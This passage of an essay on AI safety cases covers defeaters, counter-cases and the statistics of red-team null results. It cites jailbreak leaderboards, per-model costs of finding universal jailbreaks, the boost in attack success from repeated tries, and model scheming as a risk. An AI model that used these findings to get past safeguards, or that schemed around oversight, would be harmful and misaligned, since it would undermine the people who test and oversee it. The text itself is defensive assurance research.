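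A developer could fill in all eight fields and still write a useless claim. For example, "M 2.1 does not enable a ten-year-old to shut down a power station within five minutes" is precise, refutable and almost certainly true. Critics of narrow claims are right that precision alone does not make a claim useful. A developer can catch this problem by checking whether the claim still supports the decision it was written for.

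The developer can check a claim's scope by writing the decision above the claim that supports it and asking, for each exclusion, whether the decision would still be right if the excluded thing went wrong. If it wouldn't be, the developer needs another claim to cover the exclusion, or somebody with authority has to accept the risk openly.

M's claim fails this check because the decision is whether to sell access to the public, which includes trained attackers, and the claim excludes them. If M lets a professional criminal work twice as fast, its developer should want to know that before selling access. The same claim would come much closer to supporting a decision to give accounts only to the pupils in a beginners' programming class.

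The proofs for the 123 libraries raise the same issue. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V. Leip's company works on x86 proofs and so has an interest in saying this, but it is plainly correct. A business that runs one of the libraries on x86 servers is not running the compiled code that the proof covers. The proof is still good evidence that the library's source code lacks certain memory errors, which may be enough for choosing between two libraries but would not be enough for certifying a server on which lives depend.

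Several narrow claims can also each hold while the total risk is too high. Suppose ten independent dangers each carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the developer has set its limit at 0.5%. Each danger passes when judged alone, but the total is about 1%. Goemans and colleagues therefore require a separate claim that the list of risks is complete and the total is acceptable. They describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. Narrow claims do not remove that uncertainty, but they help a reviewer see where it lies.

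### When no strong claim is available

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that companies are unlikely to have a strong safety claim when they most need one. His standard is a thorough, auditable argument that a company's total chance of causing an existential catastrophe is below roughly 0.25%. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts, he thinks they have less than a 20% chance of producing such an argument.

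Two obstacles are security and scheming. The company would have to protect its model from theft by the most capable state hackers. Greenblatt sees about a 15% chance that all the evidence on scheming would turn out favourable, and even then he would put the chance of scheming at around 3%. The company would need a further argument that the risk was about twelve times lower, and scheming alone would still use up the whole 0.25%. Close oversight of the model might provide that reduction, but he sees perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would be infeasible at a tolerable cost.

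These are one person's estimates, and Greenblatt accepts that they depend heavily on prior beliefs. But his conclusion would hold even for someone four times as optimistic, who would put the best-case chance of scheming at 0.75%, still three times the limit.

He also expects companies to go ahead without the argument, because they would lose their place at the frontier if they paused for long. More controversially, he thinks that a company notably more responsible than its rivals often should go ahead, because it could use its systems to reduce the danger from the others. He recognises the problem that the leaders of less responsible companies will reason the same way about themselves.

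Greenblatt makes a related complaint that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence of risk throughout development. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't help a company that cannot obtain the evidence.

Such a company can still make an accurate claim. With invented figures, it might read:

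> We have not shown that the risk of catastrophe from this system over the next year is below 0.25%. We estimate it at 1% to 5%. Most of that risk comes from scheming, which our tests cannot rule out. We are deploying the system because we believe that stopping would leave the field to less careful developers.

A reviewer can challenge the estimate without settling the argument about rivals, and a government can accept the estimate but reject that argument. A developer will be most tempted to cut the opening sentence, but without it readers may assume that the developer has supported its estimate to the standard of a safety case.

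## Searching for defeaters before the reviewers do

A developer can admit only the doubts it knows about, so it has to search for the ones it has missed. If it finds a serious one before release, it can still change the system, run another test or narrow the claim. By the time a reviewer finds it, people may already be relying on the claim. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, compare a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system. Safety engineers search a design for hazards before anyone builds it, and they can search an argument for defeaters in much the same way.

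### Three kinds of defeater

The philosopher John Pollock studied how people can reasonably believe something and then reasonably give it up when they learn more. He distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the premises, even if true, don't support the conclusion. Software engineers later added the undermining defeater, which is a reason to distrust the evidence itself.

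Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, illustrate all three with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

- Tweety is a penguin, so the conclusion is false (rebutting).
- Tweety is a bat, so the evidence is wrong (undermining).
- Tweety is a bird of a species that flies but is still too young, so the premise is true and the conclusion is in doubt (undercutting).

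In the second case, the argument fails but its conclusion is still true, because bats can fly. METR similarly judged that Anthropic's survey of 16 employees did not support a conclusion that METR itself accepted.

Bloomfield and colleagues build this caution into their logic, which allows a claim to be true, false or unsupported. If a defeater turns out to be correct, they normally mark the claim it attacks as unsupported, and mark it as false only if the defeater is the claim's exact opposite. They apply the same rule further up the argument. If a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks stealth, and a reviewer shows that it has stealth, the safety claim becomes unsupported rather than false, because the model might be safe for some other reason.

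### Counting the doubts that remain

Goodenough and colleagues base their method, eliminative argumentation, on an idea Francis Bacon published in 1620, that people establish a theory by ruling out the reasons it might be false. On this view, a successful test doesn't support a claim until someone identifies which doubt it removes.

Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs that showed no user errors. They list six doubts about it:

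| Doubt | Status |
|---|---|
| The experts reviewed an old design. | Eliminated |
| The review process was deficient. | Eliminated |
| The logs were inaccurate. | Eliminated |
| There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity. | Eliminated |
| The users were not typical. | Remains |
| The conditions of use were not typical. | Remains |

Goodenough and colleagues write the resulting confidence as 4|6, which they read as "four out of six". It is not a fraction and doesn't mean the claim has a 67% chance of being true.

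The count is misleading when the list of doubts is incomplete. A careless team that thought of only the first two doubts would eliminate both and report 2|2, which the method defines as total confidence. The careful team would report 4|6, although it knows more about the keypad and has eliminated those two doubts and two more. The count also weights every doubt equally, so a badly kept log counts as much as a test on the wrong kind of user.

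Goodenough and colleagues reply that the second number is "not so interesting" and that readers should look at the doubts that remain. This is better than comparing scores, but it doesn't make the comparison sound, because the careless team has no doubts remaining. Their method also lists incompleteness as a defeater, which is a more useful precaution. For the keypad, they include the doubt that somebody may have missed a relevant design error. A reader can then ask what the team did to remove that doubt, although the method has no rule for deciding when it is gone.

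### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby set out a more demanding method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The developer first builds a positive case, in which each step follows logically from the one below and the evidence at the bottom is strong. The developer then searches for defeaters, and finally assesses the residual doubts, which are the defeaters it could not remove and proposes to accept.

The finished case must be indefeasible, which means the developer must be confident that the claim is true and that nobody has overlooked or left unresolved a doubt that could change the decision. This is a very high standard for a claim about a language model, and nobody can check directly for doubts that everyone has overlooked. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the search for hazards, on which such confidence may rest, "can never be declared perfect". In practice, applying the standard requires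 judging how hard capable people have looked.

Any doubt counts from the moment somebody raises it, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Until the developer deals with it, the claim it attacks is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on that one. The developer has three options:

- It can refute the defeater and keep the refutation on file for later reviewers who have the same doubt.
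- It can agree with the defeater and change the argument, the system or both.
- It can accept the defeater as a residual doubt, with a written reason why the risk is tolerable.

Bloomfield and colleagues call a case "closed" only when it has no unresolved defeaters and no unsupported claims. A case with an unresolved defeater therefore stays open, even if its owner has declared it complete.

One of their examples is an electrician's claim that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. Somebody objects that any of the three might work today and fail next week. The objection shows that "OK" was too vague, though not that anything is wrong with the light. The electrician now has to say how long the light should last and give evidence that it will.

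#### Using a counter-case to find doubts

People who have just written an argument struggle to think of objections to it. As a remedy, Bloomfield and Rushby urge AI developers to write more counter-cases and to look deliberately for contrary evidence. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case wrote three counter-cases, but a developer can also write one about its own claim before release.

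The author starts from the opposite claim and builds the best argument for it from the developer's own records. Some steps in that argument will succeed, and each one is a problem for the original claim. Others would succeed if some further fact were true, which gives the author a list of facts to check. The exercise helps because most people find it easier to explain in detail how they would win the other side's argument than what could be wrong with their own.

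A decision-maker's own discomfort is a less formal source of doubts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* treats "felt unease" as a way to discover defeaters, so an executive who feels uneasy about a release but can't say why should record the feeling and have somebody investigate it.

### A worked list for one claim

The developer of the invented model M 2.1 claims that, until June 30, 2027, the model does not enable untrained people to find or exploit software flaws as well as apprentices do. Suppose that untrained people using M 2.1 completed an average of 6 of the 40 test tasks, while apprentices without it completed 12. The claim then appears to hold by a wide margin.

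The developer now writes a counter-case, arguing that M does bring untrained people up to apprentice level. The author looks for the tasks on which M helped most, the people it would help most and the ways in which the test might have understated its effect. This produces six defeaters:

| Defeater | Kind | What the developer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average hides a kind of flaw at which untrained people match apprentices. | Rebutting | On the 8 website tasks, untrained people averaged 4 and apprentices averaged 3. | Correct |
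| New free software will lift untrained people to apprentice level before the claim expires. | Rebutting | The developer puts the chance at 5% and will retest every month. | Accepted |
| The testers used an older version of M. | Undermining | Server records show that they used version 2.1. | Refuted |
| The participants barely used M, so their scores reveal little about it. | Undermining | They sent M a median of 45 messages per task. | Refuted |
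| The tasks leave out a kind of software that attackers target. | Undercutting | None of the 40 tasks involves a phone app. | Correct |
| Untrained people who have practised with M do much better than beginners. | Undercutting | Every participant was new to M, and nobody has tested practised users. | Open |

The three kinds of defeater are not always easy to tell apart. The doubt about practised users would be a rebutting defeater if somebody had already found practised users who matched apprentices. The kinds are most useful as prompts. A team whose list contains only complaints about the evidence has probably not asked whether the claim is false or whether the test was relevant.

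The two refuted defeaters don't change the claim. The website result shows that part of the claim is false, even though M never reached the 12-task mark at which the developer had said the claim would fail. Quietly excluding websites from the claim would be misleading, because a customer would want to know about that result. The missing phone apps are not evidence about M's ability, but their absence leaves the claim about phone apps unsupported.

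The developer accepts the doubt about new software. It records a 5% chance that the claim becomes false before it expires, with up to a month before a retest reveals this. A named manager signs for the risk. A developer can reasonably accept a few risks of this size if the total risk stays tolerable.

That leaves the doubt about practice. Under Assurance 2.0, this one open defeater is enough to make the original claim unsupported, however many others the developer has refuted. The developer could run a study of practised users, which might take three months. For now, it narrows the claim:

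> Even with its safeguards off, M 2.1 does not enable untrained people who are new to it to find or exploit flaws in desktop and server programs as well as apprentices do. This claim expires on June 30, 2027. We estimate a 5% chance that new free software will make it false before then, and we retest every month. M 2.1 does bring these people up to apprentice level on websites. We have not tested it on phone apps or with people who have practised using it.

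The original limits on time, money and outside help still apply. The new claim has better support than the old one, but it is a weaker basis for selling M to the public, because customers will practise. The developer therefore needs to finish the study before selling M, or somebody with authority has to accept that risk as well. The website result might be reason enough not to sell M in its present form.

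### Estimating confidence in numbers

The 5% in M's claim is a guess, and developers would have to guess many such figures to quantify their confidence in a whole safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried to make the guesses more systematic. It applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues and used a panel of language models to estimate how likely the template's defeaters were to be correct.

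The panel followed the Delphi method, in which experts give separate answers, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which played 40 roles such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst. They answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close together.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all settled after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. This was partly because it gave less extreme probabilities. Calibration is only part of good forecasting, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving the average rate for every question, which doesn't help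 anyone tell which events will happen.

The panel then rated eight defeaters from the template:

| Defeater | Estimated chance that it is correct |
|---|---|
| Threat actors' own data undermine the evaluation. | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring. | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed. | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities. | 68% |
| Developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. | 67% |
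| Evaluators may choose biased tasks under pressure. | 66% |
| The developer cannot see all the ways people enhance the model. | 62% |
| The model schemes and gets past fine-tuning. | 19% |

Over ten repetitions, each estimate typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett, Fox and colleagues value this consistency because human experts' estimates are hard to reproduce. But 50 copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. Several of the defeaters, as published, also can't be checked the way the Metaculus questions could. For example, "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has no date or threshold, so nobody could find out whether 71% was a good estimate.

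Even good estimates for the parts of a case produce discouraging totals. Barrett, Fox and colleagues took a fragment with seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each one:

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

If the developer were 90% confident in each component, the same calculation would give about 48%. Assurance 2.0 also has a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts. Seven doubts of 10% total 70%, leaving 30% confidence. A full safety case has many more than seven components, and some are predictions about people, such as whether executives would take a profitable system offline within a day.

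These totals may be too pessimistic because they assume that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them fails, whereas a developer can sometimes support a claim with two separate arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute numbers and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument. Practitioners are more sceptical. In interviews that Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

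Barrett, Fox and colleagues conclude that it is hard to justify a number for a whole case, but that trying to produce one can improve the case. They suggest using the estimates to decide which defeaters to tackle first, based on how likely each is to be correct, how much damage it would do and how much work it would take to resolve. For M, a developer who thought practice more likely to matter would run the study of practised users before a test on phone apps. A rough guess is good enough for setting priorities, but not for telling the public that a system is 95% certain to be safe.

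### Defeater Cards

A list of defeaters is of little use to a later reviewer who can't tell where each one came from or why somebody dismissed it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, surveyed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. They cover its origin, who raised it, the reasoning behind it, the response and the arguments on each side. The team turned them into a form organised around six questions. A card for the open doubt about M might read:

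| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does the defeater attack? | The step from a test of beginners to a claim about all untrained people. The counter-case revealed it. |
| Why does it matter? | Customers may use M every day, and the participants had never used it. The possible impact is high. |
| Who examined it? | Two testers and a security engineer, all employees. |
| When does it apply? | From about the first month of use. |
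| Where does it apply? | The hosted service, with the web browser and the tool for running code. |
| How is the developer responding? | A three-month study of practised users. Until then, the claim covers beginners only. |

A card also has fields for its version number, date, status, the limits of the response and the remaining risks. Some defeaters that Gohar and colleagues found in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", and the questions are meant to make people explain how the failure would happen.

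There is little evidence that the cards help. Gohar and colleagues filled in one card for a drone and one for a molecular program, in which DNA strands carry out logical operations. They published twelve more cards covering seven systems, but left user studies to future work. Nobody has yet shown that reviewers with cards find more problems than reviewers without them.

The drone card also shows that a complete form can contain a weak argument. It cites delays of more than 1.5 seconds as a violation of a 2-second limit, although a delay of 1.6 seconds would be within it. But a reader can spot the problem only because the card includes the figures.

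### Padding, self-marking and the endless list

A developer could fill its list with easy defeaters to look thorough. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking", a term that also covers leaving out or misclassifying the hard ones. Padding improves the score under the counting method, since adding and eliminating 20 trivial doubts would turn the keypad's 4|6 into 24|26. It wouldn't sway a reader who looks only at the remaining doubts, because there would still be two. Nor would it help under Assurance 2.0, where a single open defeater keeps the top claim unsupported.

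Neither defence works against omission. If a developer never writes down the doubt about practised users, its case will be closed and its record will show no open doubts. Gohar and colleagues suggest formal criteria for completeness, automated searches of logs and past failures, and assessment by third parties. The first two would catch familiar kinds of doubt, but a new kind will usually have to be found by a person or a model with a reason to look for it.

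The developer also decides which of its own doubts count as refuted and which risks are small enough to accept. A written reason for each decision lets others check it, but it doesn't make the decision impartial. Barrett, Fox and colleagues therefore recommend bringing in "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the developer, whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the reasoning. Outside review is the best available answer, although the reviewers depend on what the developer shows them. A reviewer without M's results for each type of task, for example, could not have discovered the problem with websites.

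Safety engineers disagree about whether outside reviewers should see the developer's list of defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep refuted defeaters available so reviewers can see which doubts the developer considered. Their colleague Shankar replies that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". A sensible compromise is for reviewers to write their own list first, then compare it with the developer's.

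That comparison also helps with the most basic objection to the method, that the list of possible doubts never ends. Goodenough and colleagues accept this, but say that people stop in practice when no further doubt seems credible, and that their method makes this decision visible. The reply is fair, since every decision to release a system involves stopping somewhere. But a doubt can seem implausible because nobody involved knows enough to take it seriously, so a decision to stop is not evidence that the list is complete.

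Two independent lists of doubts provide some evidence of how many doubts both lists missed. Suppose the developer lists 12 serious doubts and a reviewer lists 10, of which 6 are the same. The reviewer has found half of the developer's doubts, and if she also found half of all doubts, the total is about 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about four are still missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because two people are likely to notice the same obvious doubts and miss the same obscure ones.

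## How much a failed attack campaign proves

A system can have hidden flaws even when the safety argument for it has no open doubts, so developers also pay people to attack the system. A test or attack campaign that finds no failure is called a null result. Some risk always remains after a null result, and in simple cases a tester can calculate how much.

### The rule of three

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

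$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the success rate when n independent attempts all fail, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

None of the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production classifiers got detailed answers to all eight questions. The upper bound on the success rate is therefore 3/198,000, or about 1.5 in 100,000 attempts. If the true rate were that high, another 100,000 attempts would have about a 78% chance of at least one success.

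The bound is only an upper limit. The true rate could be a thousand times lower, or zero, and the campaign would probably have looked the same. Estimating the rate requires a starting assumption. If we start by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the campaign's results imply about a 34% chance of at least one success in the next 100,000 attempts and about a 50% chance in the next 198,000. Under the same assumption, a clean run of any length leaves about a 50% chance of at least one success in another run of that length, provided the attacks stay the same. The starting assumption is arbitrary, but the calculation shows that a long clean run is weaker evidence than it sounds.

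Independence is the harder condition to meet, because attackers reuse ideas and learn from their failures. If the 198,000 attempts consisted of 200 ideas, each tried in 990 slight variations that nearly always succeed or fail together, the campaign would amount to roughly 200 trials. The upper bound on the chance that a new idea works would then be 3/200, or 1.5%. At that rate, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of 100 new ideas works. A campaign report should therefore give the number of different ideas tried, or at least the number of people who tried them.

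An adaptive attacker's chance of success also changes over time. An attacker who has studied a filter for a month may be far more dangerous than on the first day, and an average success rate over the month would hide this.

### Anderson's million bugs

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson used similar arithmetic to argue that attackers have a statistical advantage. He imagined a large software product with a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing.

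In Anderson's example, a defender who tests for ten million hours has a 1% chance of finding any particular bug, and so finds about 10,000 of the million bugs present. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds about one. The chance that the defender already knows about that bug is only 1%, even after 10,000 times as much testing. Anderson's published figures, 100,000 bugs and 10%, are ten times too high for his own inputs, and correcting them strengthens his argument.

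The example also shows how little a short campaign can prove. An attacker who finds one bug per 1,000 hours on average will find none in 1,000 hours about 37% of the time. A bug bounty of that length could therefore easily find nothing in a product with a million bugs. Fixing the 10,000 bugs the defender found would hardly matter, since 990,000 would remain.

Anderson considered several things that might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker needs 100 times as many hours, but that is still a hundredth of the defender's effort. A single repair might remove a large class of bugs, or engineers might make the security-critical part small enough to search thoroughly. For a language model, the closest equivalent to the single repair is probably a classifier that checks answers, because it can stop attacks nobody has thought of yet, as long as it detects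 the harmful answer.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Anderson assumed the number of bugs, but testers can sometimes estimate it from what they find. Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count wild animals, estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. Comparing a developer's list of doubts with a reviewer's uses the same calculation.

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team has found a third of the first team's flaws, so the estimated total is three times its own 10, or about 30:

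$$N \approx \frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30$$

Together the teams have found 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain.

As with the lists of doubts, the estimate is too low if some flaws are easier to find than others, and too high if the teams deliberately search different areas. Repairs also distort the estimate, since a team cannot find a flaw that the developer fixed before the team started. Microsoft discusses this problem for products that change during testing and suggests comparing only the code that the tested versions share.

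The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. With three flaws in common instead of four, it would be 40, and with five it would be 24. Microsoft puts the method's error at roughly a factor of two and recommends at least ten flaws from each side with three or four in common, so this example barely qualifies. Its *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* also warns that some bugs may belong to classes nobody knows about yet. If neither team has the idea for a new kind of attack, both will miss it, and a large overlap in the flaws they did find will still make them look thorough.

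The attacks that different AI models find may overlap less than one would expect. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three leading language models attack AI agents. In the most extreme case, the three models together found 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one found alone, so the best attacker had found only about 42% of the attacks known to be possible.

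A different estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only one list of reports, but the list must include repeats. Suppose a bounty receives 40 successful reports, and 8 of them describe a technique that appears in no other report. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next successful report will describe a new technique is 8/40, or 20%, because any of the 40 reports could have arrived last, and only those 8 would then have been new to the developer.

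The calculation assumes that future reports will come from the same kind of people working in the same way. Many bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, so testers may not report repeats, which would make the estimate too high. If testers copy one another's techniques, the estimate will be too low. The calculation also covers only how often new techniques will turn up, not how many exist or how much harm they could do.

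Neither method works on an empty list. If a campaign found no universal jailbreaks, testers could still apply either method to lesser successes, such as attacks that got answers to some of the questions. The result would describe those lesser flaws, though it might also suggest how thoroughly the testers had searched.

### The limits of reliability testing

Software engineers faced the limits of testing long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took as their main example the requirement that critical aircraft systems cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours without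 a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

Finding and fixing faults along the way helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated average time to the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first and last rows, testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining faults cause failures less often, and removing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

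A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. The same should apply when a developer patches a safeguard after a jailbreak, because the hours without a failure before the patch were recorded on a different system.

Their most serious warning for AI safety is that test results predict reliability only if the test inputs are statistically similar to those in real use. An aircraft maker can estimate how often a plane meets turbulence, but an attacker picks whatever input is most likely to work. A bound on the failure rate in ordinary traffic may therefore be nearly useless for predicting attacks, even if it is useful for predicting accidents.

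*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while another part of the standard recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Bloomfield and Rushby call red teaming a weak form of assurance and note that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude greater than everyday systems do.

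Readers often took the 1993 paper to mean that nobody could support a claim stronger than about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set any such limit and say that the strongest supportable claim depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheaper computers had also made very large simulated tests feasible. Once a tester can run enough trials, the main question becomes whether the test equipment works and whether the "oracle", which decides if each result counts as a failure, can be trusted. AI developers often face this question because they can run hundreds of thousands of prompts but have to let another model grade the answers.

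### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

The rule of three treats all failed attempts alike, although some come much closer to succeeding than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model's answers vary, so a prompt it refuses once might work if sent a million times. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows the bad behaviour.

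Even a tiny chance of success per prompt adds up over many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will work. Usually a few prompts are far more dangerous than the rest, and a larger set is likely to include one more dangerous than any in a smaller set. The forecast estimates how quickly the danger of the worst prompt increases as the set grows.

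Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If Q(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, then

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

The forecaster estimates a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line to a larger n. With invented figures, the forecast might look like this:

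| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt works on one try |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

The exponent halves at each step, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. A tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure, but the pattern suggests a serious risk of failure at 100,000 prompts.

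Jones and colleagues had a model write prompts asking for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

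A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety claim, but a null result with no forecast would be even less useful to a developer. The larger weakness is that the forecast assumes future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts and that nobody will adapt them. It also requires either many repeated answers or access to the model's internal probabilities, which outside testers often don't have. Most of the experiments measured the chance that the model would produce a particular sentence or keyword, which is a rough proxy for useful help.

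### Success rates and repeated tries

Testers usually report the share of attacks that succeed, but this figure depends heavily on how many tries each attacker gets. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded on the first turn. The success rate rose to between 8.3% and 19.0% when the attacker could see the agent's replies and try again for up to 15 rounds.

Adaptation may explain the increase, but repetition alone could account for much of it. An attacker who makes fifteen independent tries, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. In either case, developers can learn little from a one-turn test about a product that lets people keep trying.

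An average can also hide a weak spot. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but on one of the 21 scenarios, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. The 95% confidence intervals for that scenario are wide, at 36% to 80% and 1% to 30%, but a customer whose product resembled it would want to know about these results.

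The same problem appears without any attacker. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and every close variant of a question. The exam does not test safeguards, but a safeguard has to meet the stricter standard because an attacker can rephrase a request and needs to succeed only once. If a filter has a 97% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, there is about a 46% chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through.

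### Hours and money

Expert hours give a better idea of what a real attacker would need. They can also differ greatly between types of request, which a single overall figure would hide. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. But how much an expert can do in an hour depends on their skill and tools, so better AI tools could make an old figure misleading.

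The effort behind an attack is easier to compare with an attacker's budget when it is measured in money, as the nonprofit FAR.AI did in a public ranking of safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques into over 100 million possible attacks. In July 2026, the researchers ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer on four leading models. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

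| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. A bound based on random attacks could therefore badly understate what a skilled attacker would achieve.

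#### What the $14,200 means

Timm and colleagues write that, with 95% confidence, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. The figure is an estimate based on the rule of three. None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of universal attacks is about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker would need about 333 attacks on average, at a total cost of $14,200. "At least" is too strong because this is an average. About 26% of attackers facing that rate would succeed within their first 100 attacks, for less than a third of the money.

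The figure is the same $14,200 wherever the random search found nothing, including for biological requests on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reflects the size of the search, so it cannot show which of the models that the search failed to break is stronger.

The dollar figures also depend on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 on cyber requests at $24. The technical paper gives $206 for an attacker who screens attacks cheaply before confirming that one works reliably, and $954 for one who skips the screening. The $24 is probably the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which makes a model with many similar jailbreaks look especially cheap to break. Timm and colleagues discounted near-duplicates when calculating the other two figures. The models' ranking stayed the same when they varied their assumptions,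 so it is more reliable than any single price. None of the prices includes the cost of building the toolkit.

#### The grader and the missing attacks

The leaderboard used automated graders to judge attacks, and they missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified. For biological requests, they missed 33%. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only about 67% on average and would not count as universal. The misses can't be spread quite so evenly, since ten of the expert's attacks passed the bar for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3. But grader misses may partly explain the zeros for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

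Missed jailbreaks are less likely to explain the results for Claude and GPT. Human reviewers checked 100 random responses each from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after resolving disagreements, found no successful jailbreaks. By the rule of three, up to 3% of such responses from each model could still be missed jailbreaks.

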